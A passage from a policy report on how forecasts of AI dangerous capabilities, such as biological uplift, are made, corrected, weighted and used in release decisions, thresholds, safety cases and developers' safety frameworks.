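The correction cuts the experts' average Brier score on the four test outcomes from 0.58 to 0.31, but it increases the error on the trial from 22 percentage points to 47. The 27% is a share of people rather than the probability of an event, but the correction would also have made probability forecasts for the trial less accurate. It would have raised a 60% forecast that at least a tenth of the AI group would succeed to 82%, increasing the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.67.

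A developer could use one correction for forecasts of test scores and another for forecasts of uplift. The uplift correction would divide the odds by about seven, which turns 27% into 5%. But many questions about a release involve both test performance and uplift. If a panel gives a 10% chance that a model can significantly help a novice make a weapon, the test-score correction raises this to 25% and the uplift correction lowers it to 1.6%. To choose between the corrections, the developer has to judge whether the panel is more likely to be wrong about the model's knowledge or about what novices can do with it.

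The size of the shift is uncertain too. The superforecasters in the same tournament would have needed their odds multiplied by about nine. Without the Olympiad question, which could only resolve early if forecasts were too low, the experts' factor falls from three to 2.3. Tripling the odds would have had mixed results on the AI Digest forecasts for 2025. It would have improved the average Brier score on OpenAI's three risk ratings from 0.258 to 0.083. On the five benchmarks, it would have raised each forecaster's median to her original 75th percentile. That would have helped on Cybench, but two of the group's medians were already almost exact and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

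Forecasters also correct themselves. After seeing the laboratory result, they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Dividing those odds by seven as well would give 1%, about a fifth of the success rate novices achieved with 2025 models.

### Weighting experts by their performance

A developer could instead give more weight to people who have forecast well in the past. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a formal way to do this, called the classical model. European and American authorities used it for nuclear safety in the 1990s, and it informed decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

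Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will learn. For each question, they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value below her 5th percentile, nine between her 5th percentile and her median, nine between her median and her 95th percentile, and one above her 95th percentile. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern by at least as much as she did.

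A virologist scores 0.62 if the true values fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 into her four groups, and a colleague scores 0.006 if they fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 into his. To weight the experts, the analyst multiplies each score by a measure of informativeness, which roughly doubles when an expert's ranges halve in width. Even if the colleague's ranges are half as wide as the virologist's, he gets only about 2% of the total weight. The analyst drops everyone who scores below a cut-off, chosen to give the combined forecast the best score on the test questions, and then takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

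In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested the model on 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and averaged the results over the possible splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their typical score was 1.63 times as high.

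On the held-out questions, performance weighting raised the combined score because it gave narrower, more informative ranges. Its forecasts were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54. The size of the gain depended on having at least one very good expert. Performance weighting about doubled the combined score where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but raised it by only about a fifth elsewhere.

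*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier validation measured success by the product of calibration and informativeness, which also sets the weights. Cooke and his co-authors used this measure too. Holding out some of the questions makes the test fairer, but the measure still favours the model.

The advantage of performance weighting looks smaller when measured by distance from the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 65% larger than performance weighting did, and 46% larger than an equally weighted combination of the experts' whole distributions. Performance weighting therefore cut the error of the equally weighted combination by only about 12%. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for ranges and combining their whole distributions. Averaging more best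 guesses may not help either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that a few experts' errors are so large that the average may never converge.

For AI, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. The classical-model study *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal test question as one whose answer is not yet known but will be later. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* specifies that test questions should be closely related to the question of interest. Researchers studying food poisoning could ask how many of 11,277 samples of raw beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The equivalent for uplift would be to ask about the results of past trials, but there are very few. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main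 weaknesses.

Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on questions about benchmark scores could make uplift forecasts worse. Domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, so they would probably have received more weight, but superforecasters were the most accurate on the laboratory trial. This gives a developer no reason to expect benchmark-based weights to work, though it doesn't prove that they would make forecasts worse, because the two panels had different members.

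Benchmarks also rise together, but the classical model assumes that test questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when questions share a cause, the model makes well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In simulations, it rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real panels on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

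A single surprise that raises every benchmark score could therefore give nearly all the weight to one forecaster who happened to predict high scores. In the political violence panel, the classical model gave one expert 98% of the weight, even though that expert's calibration score was below 0.001. Allowing for dependence between questions moved 13% of the weight to two other experts, but Calleo still concludes that the panel as a whole was poorly calibrated.

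### Extending trends

Another option is to rely more on extrapolating past data and less on experts. In the 2022 tournament, even the median of everyone's forecasts was no more accurate than a simple trend rule. Extrapolation works best when a quantity has grown steadily for a long time and is not close to a ceiling.

The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extended the trend had long predicted that AI would overtake top human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. AI had probably matched them by July 2026, so Silver's forecast already looks far too slow.

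Forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.6 months on its newer tasks. Over two years, the slower rate produces an 11-fold increase and the faster one 100-fold. Trends can also break, as the trend in AI companies' revenue did in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew 4.8-fold. Sarma and colleagues consider some trends informative, such as those in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware, but they want monitoring that can also detect sudden breaks.

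A trend in scores cannot show how high a score has to be before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a developer's trend line gives an 80% chance that its next model will reach a certain virology score. Experts give a 25% chance that a model with that score would significantly help novices, and a 5% chance that a model with a lower score would. The overall chance that the next model would significantly help novices is then 21% (0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5%).

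If the trend line is unreliable and the chance of reaching the score could be anything from 60% to 95%, the overall chance still lies between 17% and 24%. If the experts' 25% estimate could be anything from 5% to 50%, the overall chance lies between 5% and 41%. A better trend line would therefore help this developer little, because its main uncertainty is about what the score means. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot panel also disagreed about this, interpreting the same hacking tasks very differently.

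### AI forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. It uses two kinds of yes-or-no question. A program generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, while "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, a first for AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce a result at least as unfavourable to the system 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. The tests did not detect a difference in accuracy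 between AI and superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equally accurate. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in their staying ahead, had already published several objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, against 0.059 for the best AI. The July results made that comparison out of date, but other objections still apply. The superforecasters answered many questions quickly and without working in teams, and about eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment normally uses at least 16. AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them.

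Some AI systems also copied market prices. When researchers included these prices in the prompt, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a sensible way to get a good score, but it can't help a developer judge whether its unreleased model could help someone grow a virus, because no market covers that question.

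As a reader of the institute's earlier article pointed out, the comparison puts AI at a disadvantage by setting a single system against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

Accuracy on ForecastBench may not carry over to forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Jackson and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't cover the technical questions that matter for AI risk. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse. But people, too, can learn only from the past, and superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

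Agreement between AI and human forecasters doesn't show that their forecasts are reliable. The blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. All three may be using the same reasoning, and no one will know until 2040 whether it is right. The AI systems also put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander was reluctant to accept those figures, partly because AI experts have predicted the future of AI better than superforecasters before.

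*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an attempt to use a panel of AI models for judgements of this kind. The researchers first tested the panel on resolved Metaculus questions, then asked it about arguments that an AI system is safe. A good result on the Metaculus questions shows that the panel can forecast widely reported public events, but a safety argument may depend on evidence that only the developer has. The researchers also gave more weight to panellists whose answers varied least between rounds, which rewards consistency whether or not the answers are right.

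A developer could give an AI forecaster its unpublished test results, which it might hesitate to show an outside panel. To find out whether this improves the forecasts, the developer could have the AI predict the results of internal tests before running them, then score its predictions. The developer still couldn't score forecasts of uplift without more trials on people.

### Insiders

Employees of AI companies see unpublished results, but they may also own shares in the company, want to release what they have built, or have joined because they expected rapid progress. These influences don't all push forecasts in the same direction. A company has a reason to predict impressive abilities when it is raising money and to doubt that those abilities are dangerous when it is about to release a model.

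Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff and 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

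Anthropic's staff may expect more from AI because they have used unreleased models, or because people who expect more from AI are more likely to work there. The survey can't separate these explanations, and nobody can fully score answers about 2030 yet. The large sample doesn't help much, because colleagues share information and assumptions. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors would mean that 1,334 employees provide about as much evidence as ten independent people.

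Researchers have scored very few insider forecasts. In Todd's informal comparison, the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, which was better than most groups. The programmers in METR's first trial were insiders of another kind, since they knew the code they would be working on. Their forecasts were closer than those of outside experts, but they still wrongly expected AI to help. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers said that AI had doubled the value of their work and forecast a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. Repeating the survey would only check that forecast against more self-reports.

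Insider judgement already affects safety decisions. METR found that Anthropic's conclusion about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. They judged whether the model could stand in for a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic could check these forecasts after three months and record which employees were right.

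Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also acknowledge that AI companies are in the best position to track how far AI is automating their own research. Independent forecasters could use the companies' measurements, but only if the companies shared enough of them.

### Finding the people who forecast AI best

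The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use LEAP to identify its most accurate forecasters, who disagree enough for a ranking to be useful. For example, the median forecasts for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

Cooke writes in Resources that good forecasting by experts does not correlate with citations or status. A general belief in fast progress didn't make forecasts more accurate either, at least in the AI Digest survey. There are some signs that forecasting skill lasts. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th out of the survey's 421 respondents.

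Picking the top few from a large group also selects for luck. If half of the variation in scores is luck, a forecaster who finishes two standard deviations above average should expect to finish only one above next time. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI system that came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions, and had dropped to 40th partway through the summer contest. But two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again at that point.

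A ranking of forecasters based on benchmarks may also pick the wrong people for questions about uplift. No one has shown that the people who best forecast the laboratory trial would also forecast test scores well. Organisers would have to ask the same panel both kinds of question to find people who are good at both. The first large laboratory trial took more than a year, so it will take many years to tell skill from luck in forecasting uplift unless other groups run several trials at once.

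## How accurate a forecast must be to guide a release decision

A developer that can't yet tell who forecasts uplift well can sometimes rely on a poor forecast, because the forecast only has to be accurate enough to pick the right option. Suppose adding safeguards or delaying a release causes a loss of 1 unit, and doing neither causes a loss of 50 units if the model is dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 50p, so acting is better when 50p exceeds 1, or when p is above 2%. In general, the cut-off is the loss from acting divided by the loss that acting avoids.

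If a developer adds safeguards only when the forecast probability is above 2%, a panel's forecast of 1% will lead it to release the model unprotected, which is the wrong choice if the true probability is 3%. If the panel forecasts 20%, the developer will add safeguards, which is the right choice whether the true probability is 6.7% or 60%. A threefold error can change the decision only if the forecast is between 0.67% and 6%.

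Wrong decisions near the cut-off also add little to the expected loss. A developer that does nothing about a 3% danger has an expected loss of 1.5, when acting would have meant a loss of 1, so its mistake adds 0.5. Doing nothing about a 20% danger because the panel said 1% adds 9.

Most developers have more than two options. Suppose filters on biology questions cost 0.2 and prevent 60% of the loss, while restricting the model to vetted users costs 2 and prevents 95%. Filters are then better than an open release when the forecast probability is above 0.67%, and vetting is better than filters when it is above about 10%. The developer whose panel gave answers from 2% to 40% should therefore at least add filters, and the panel's disagreement matters only for the choice between filters and vetting.

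Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formula for the cut-off, 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the developer's case B is 49 and H is 1, which again gives 2%. The paper also adds a factor for how heavily the decision-maker weighs the harms of treatment. A developer that minds an unnecessary delay twice as much as an equal loss from an attack would have a cut-off of 4%, and so would one whose safeguards prevent only half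 of the loss.

### Burden of proof

People often describe a model's danger without giving a number, in phrases such as "we cannot rule it out" and "we have no evidence that it can". These phrases imply very different cut-offs when used as reasons for a decision, though both sound like findings. The table gives an illustrative cut-off for each policy and the loss that would justify it.

| Policy | Cut-off | Loss, as a multiple of the cost of acting |
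|---|---|---|
| Act unless the developer can rule danger out | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Act when the expected loss exceeds the cost, as in the example | 2% | 50 |
| Act once danger is more likely than not | 50% | 2 |
| Act only on near-proof of danger | 95% | 1.05 |

Someone who wants near-proof of danger before adding filters is treating a biological attack as hardly worse than the inconvenience of the filters, while wanting safeguards whenever danger is conceivable assumes that they have almost no drawbacks. Few people would defend either view if they had to state it explicitly.

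If nobody has tested a model, it has not been shown to be either safe or dangerous, so the decision depends on who has to prove their case. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its tests support neither a strong argument that the risk is low nor one that it is high. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but acknowledges that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The same evidence led to different results because Anthropic needed a strong case for safety to forgo the safeguards, while the others needed a strong case for danger before they would act.

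Several proposals would put the burden of proof on developers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have them present evidence that they keep risks below limits set by regulators. *Taking control* (2023) objects that company policies built on tests for dangerous capabilities reverse this burden, because development continues until someone finds a danger. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the usual reason for putting the burden on developers is that they know more about their models than regulators do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives another reason, which is that it is more efficient for developers to work out which safety practices are adequate.

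That justification is only partly right, because governments know more about would-be attackers. *Taking control* also concedes that AI experts don't yet know how to show that a system is safe in this sense. Until they do, a strict burden on developers would effectively ban the models it covers, an outcome some of its supporters may want.

A developer that compares expected losses doesn't need a separate burden of proof. Suppose half of its panel says 0.5% and half says 20%, and the developer has no reason to trust one half more. The average is about 10%, well above the 2% threshold, so it should act even though neither side has proved its case. When the possible loss is many times the loss from taking precautions, precaution is usually the better choice if evidence is thin.

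### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use risk thresholds routinely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

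The main argument for risk thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as who might attack. Risk thresholds can also put the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so a developer can avoid spending heavily on the smaller one. If a company sets the acceptable level of risk in advance, it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

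Murray and colleagues, who favour estimating risk directly, add that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise, its makers know it needs fixing. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

The case for capability thresholds is that people can measure capabilities much more reliably than risks. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This moves the forecasting earlier, when the company has less at stake in the answer, but someone still has to estimate how much harm a given capability would cause.

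Both kinds of threshold give companies an incentive to make wishful assessments. A company can lower a risk estimate until it falls under the limit, or decline to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for changing its policy, since crossing the old thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

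Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert companies' differing thresholds into expected harm. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They made their own assumptions about how much a model able to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network would add to that cost. Under those assumptions, to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what open public access would give them.

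This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year, or between $13 billion and $133 billion across the range for cybercrime. Every figure is far above $1 billion, so a tenfold uncertainty doesn't change the verdict on public access, but it does affect whether restricting the model to vetted users would be enough. The assumptions are illustrative, and errors in several of them at once could add up to more than tenfold. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate a number.

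Their proposed capability threshold for cyberattacks doesn't use the dollar estimates. A model crosses it when its success rate on the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, giving an interval of 3% to 56%. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore cross the threshold in about 40% of ten-attempt tests.

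### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It starts from a claim such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. If a forecaster's past predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, readers can have 95% confidence in a new one.

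One study examined a small part of a safety case, the claim that a company would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument for this claim has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each component. A developer that wants 95% confidence overall therefore needs about 99.3% in each, while 90% in each would give only 48%. A more cautious method, which doesn't assume independence, adds up the doubts about each component. With 10% doubt about each of the seven, overall confidence is at least 30%.

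Few expert judgements about AI deserve 99.3% confidence, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. One remedy is to support a claim with several different arguments, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also describes. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing would both fail only 1% of the time. But if both rely on the same test, and that test did a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities, they may well fail together.

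A developer can also make a weaker claim and be more confident in it. For example, it might argue that the chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion of damage is below 1%, rather than that the model poses no risk.

Doubt about a safety case is also different from the probability of danger, because a model can be safe even if the case for its safety is flawed. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in its safety case and thinks the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous if the case fails. If a sound case would rule out danger entirely, the overall probability of danger is 1% (5% × 20%), which is under the 2% cut-off. If that 20% chance were 60%, the overall probability would be 3%, and 95% confidence would not be enough.

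Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety once models reach certain capabilities. It doesn't attach a probability to "strong", and it acknowledges that companies may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

### When another month of testing is worth its cost

An unsure developer can also wait and test further, but this is worthwhile only if the result could change its decision. Suppose the panel forecasts a 10% chance of danger, the cost of safeguards is still 1 and the loss is still 50. Without more testing, the developer should add safeguards. A month of testing would flag 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

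Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous. The test would flag 90 of those and 180 of the harmless ones, leaving 730 unflagged. Ten of the 730, or 1.4%, would be dangerous, so the developer could reasonably release them without safeguards. It would pay 270 for safeguards on the flagged models and lose 500 on the ten dangerous models the test missed, for a total of 770, compared with 1,000 for adding safeguards to every model. The test therefore saves 0.23 per model, and waiting makes sense if a month of delay and testing costs less than that.

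| Forecast before the test | Chance of danger after a clear result | Chance of danger after an alarm | Saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.04% | 1.3% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.25% | 8.4% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 33% | 0.23 |
| 20% | 3.0% | 53% | 0 |

If the forecast is 0.3%, the probability stays under 2% even after an alarm, and if it is 20%, the probability stays above 2% even after a clear result. If the month counts as a loss of 0.2, testing is worthwhile only for forecasts between about 0.9% and 10.5%. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar pair of cut-offs for doctors: a probability below which testing isn't worthwhile and a higher one above which a doctor should treat without testing.

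The quality of the test matters as much as the forecast. If poor elicitation meant that the test caught only 60% of dangerous models, a negative result would lower a 10% forecast only to 5.3%. The developer would add safeguards whatever the result, so it would have wasted the month spent testing.

Developers can often test a model while releasing it. In the example, the developer could release the model with safeguards at once, test it for a month and remove the safeguards if the test finds no dangerous capability. This doesn't delay the release, and if the cost of 1 covers a year of safeguards, it still saves about 0.2 before subtracting the cost of the test. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, shows that greater uncertainty can make it more valuable both to postpone an irreversible step and to run a small trial with limited losses. A release to vetted users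 resembles such a trial, while publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

Long studies also risk finishing after newer models have replaced the ones they tested, as happened with the laboratory trial. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause for safety research whose findings can lose value as AI advances. Pausing early is best if the findings carry over fully to later models and research is equally productive at any time. A later pause can be better if stronger models make the research more productive, or if each advance makes half of the findings useless, but it leaves the earlier period less protected.

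### Objections to the cut-off

The loss of 50 is as much a guess as the probability, because nobody knows how much harm an AI-assisted epidemic would do and people disagree about how to value lives. Societies haven't agreed on acceptable levels of older risks either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. But a developer makes this guess implicitly even if it never states one. If it releases a model without safeguards after a 5% forecast, it is acting as though the loss were less than 20 times the cost of the safeguards. It can also check whether the guess affects its decision. If the loss is anywhere from 20 to 500 times the cost, the cut-off is between 0.2% and 5%, so a 20% forecast leads to the same decision across that range.

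A guess can also look like a measurement when it is given as a number. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the estimates they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. Publishing ranges also helps, and often the developer only needs to know whether the range is above or below the cut-off.

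Wide ranges are harder to use. Suppose a panel splits over a new model as widely as forecasters did over a major outbreak, with a quarter saying 0.005% or less and a quarter saying 1% or more. Suppose also that the loss is 1,000 times the cost, so the cut-off is 0.1%. The panel's average must be at least 0.25%, even if everyone outside the top quarter says zero, so a developer that trusts all its panellists equally should act. But a developer that thinks the alarmed quarter is mistaken would decide not to, so the decision depends on which panellists the developer believes.

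Delay may also deprive people outside the company of a useful tool, including patients, researchers and the people who defend computer networks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes defenders' lost access in its model of when to publish a model's weights, along with the yearly loss from delay and the harm that occurs before release. Anthropic makes a related argument in its policy, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

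These effects change the cut-off but don't invalidate the method. If delay costs other people 2 on top of the developer's 1, the cut-off rises from 2% to 6%. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model in three months, a year's delay might avoid only a quarter of the loss, which raises the original cut-off to 8%. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way about its rivals, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

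A company that counts only its own interests makes a much larger error, because it bears the whole cost of a delay but would bear little of the loss from an attack. If it bore 1% of the loss, or 0.5 out of 50, safeguards costing 1 would not be worthwhile for it even if danger were certain. For society as a whole, the cut-off would still be 2%. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

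## How forecasts have influenced release decisions

Developers, rather than regulators, have made most release decisions, under safety frameworks that they wrote and can rewrite. These frameworks use forecasts in several places, but it is hard to show that a forecast changed what a company did, because companies publish their conclusions and some test results but rarely probabilities.

### Where the frameworks call for forecasts

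The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most explicit forecasting requirement. The code, whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each risk they divide into tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on aggregate forecasts made with other developers. They must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

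A probability distribution is much more useful here than a single date. Suppose a developer's median estimate is that it will reach the next capability tier in 18 months, and the safeguards for that tier take nine months to build. If its distribution gives a 20% chance of reaching the tier within nine months, then even if it starts building the safeguards today, it has a 20% chance of having the model first, a risk that the median alone doesn't show.

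The Code requires a date only for the next tier, so a company at the first of three tiers need not say when it will reach the third. A company at the top tier has no further tier to forecast unless it adds one. OpenAI may already have reached the top tier for cyberattacks. The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes the company's model Astra in nearly the same terms.

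Outsiders can't check these timelines. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but OpenAI's public summary of its framework contains no dates. The summary also leaves out the estimates OpenAI says it makes of the probability and severity of harm from several kinds of risk. Developers had a model to follow, since a template for the Code from METR (2025) has a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers. The AI Office could score the private estimates as companies declare that they have reached new tiers, although each company decides when to declare this.

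Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on a forecast of how fast models will improve. Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. It also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach one of these levels before its next full assessment. Google can base these thresholds on expert assessments as well as test results.

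Suppose a score of 80 on an internal test marks the critical level, full assessments are four months apart, and Google expects scores to rise by 2.5 points a month. Google would then set the alert at 70. If scores actually rise by 4 points a month, a model that scores 69 triggers no alert but passes 80 in less than three months. Forecasters have mostly underestimated test scores, so a margin based on their forecasts would probably be too small. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress speeds up, and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

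Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an explicit forecast in its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will treat a model as over the threshold if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81.

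This threshold uses the word "expects", so Anthropic can declare it crossed based on a forecast. METR estimates the recent speed-up at about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3, which shows how uncertain that judgement can be. If Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any risk report on that model that omits important information from its public version.

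Anthropic has also made a commitment that depends on a forecast about its competitors. It will delay development as needed if it has or will imminently have a model over this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one too. If Anthropic thought a rival had a 30% chance of catching up within a year, it would probably lack such evidence, and the commitment wouldn't apply. Uncertainty about rivals therefore weakens Anthropic's obligation to be cautious, although the company has added safeguards because of uncertainty about its own models' biological abilities.

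OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* creates a need for forecasts because some of its rules apply before a model is finished. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the more dangerous Critical threshold, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. If OpenAI waited to test the finished model, it could discover too late that it had needed those safeguards, so it has to judge during training how capable the model is likely to become.

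At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes these judgements. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. It may also hear from outside experts. Top executives can reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case for doing so relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its oversight trust must also approve it.

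None of the three companies publishes a probability of danger at which it would act. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers' frameworks against risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. AI risk management is young, and the scores are partly out of date because companies have since revised their frameworks. Vagueness can also be deliberate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the company's 2026 policy. A flexible policy lets a company respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but it can also leave outsiders unable to predict what the company will do, even if they correctly forecast a model's abilities.

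### Biological safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse, which it had not used before. These included filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. In a small trial described in the model's system card, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The participants did not have to carry out their plans in a laboratory, so Anthropic still had to judge how useful the plans would be to a real attacker.

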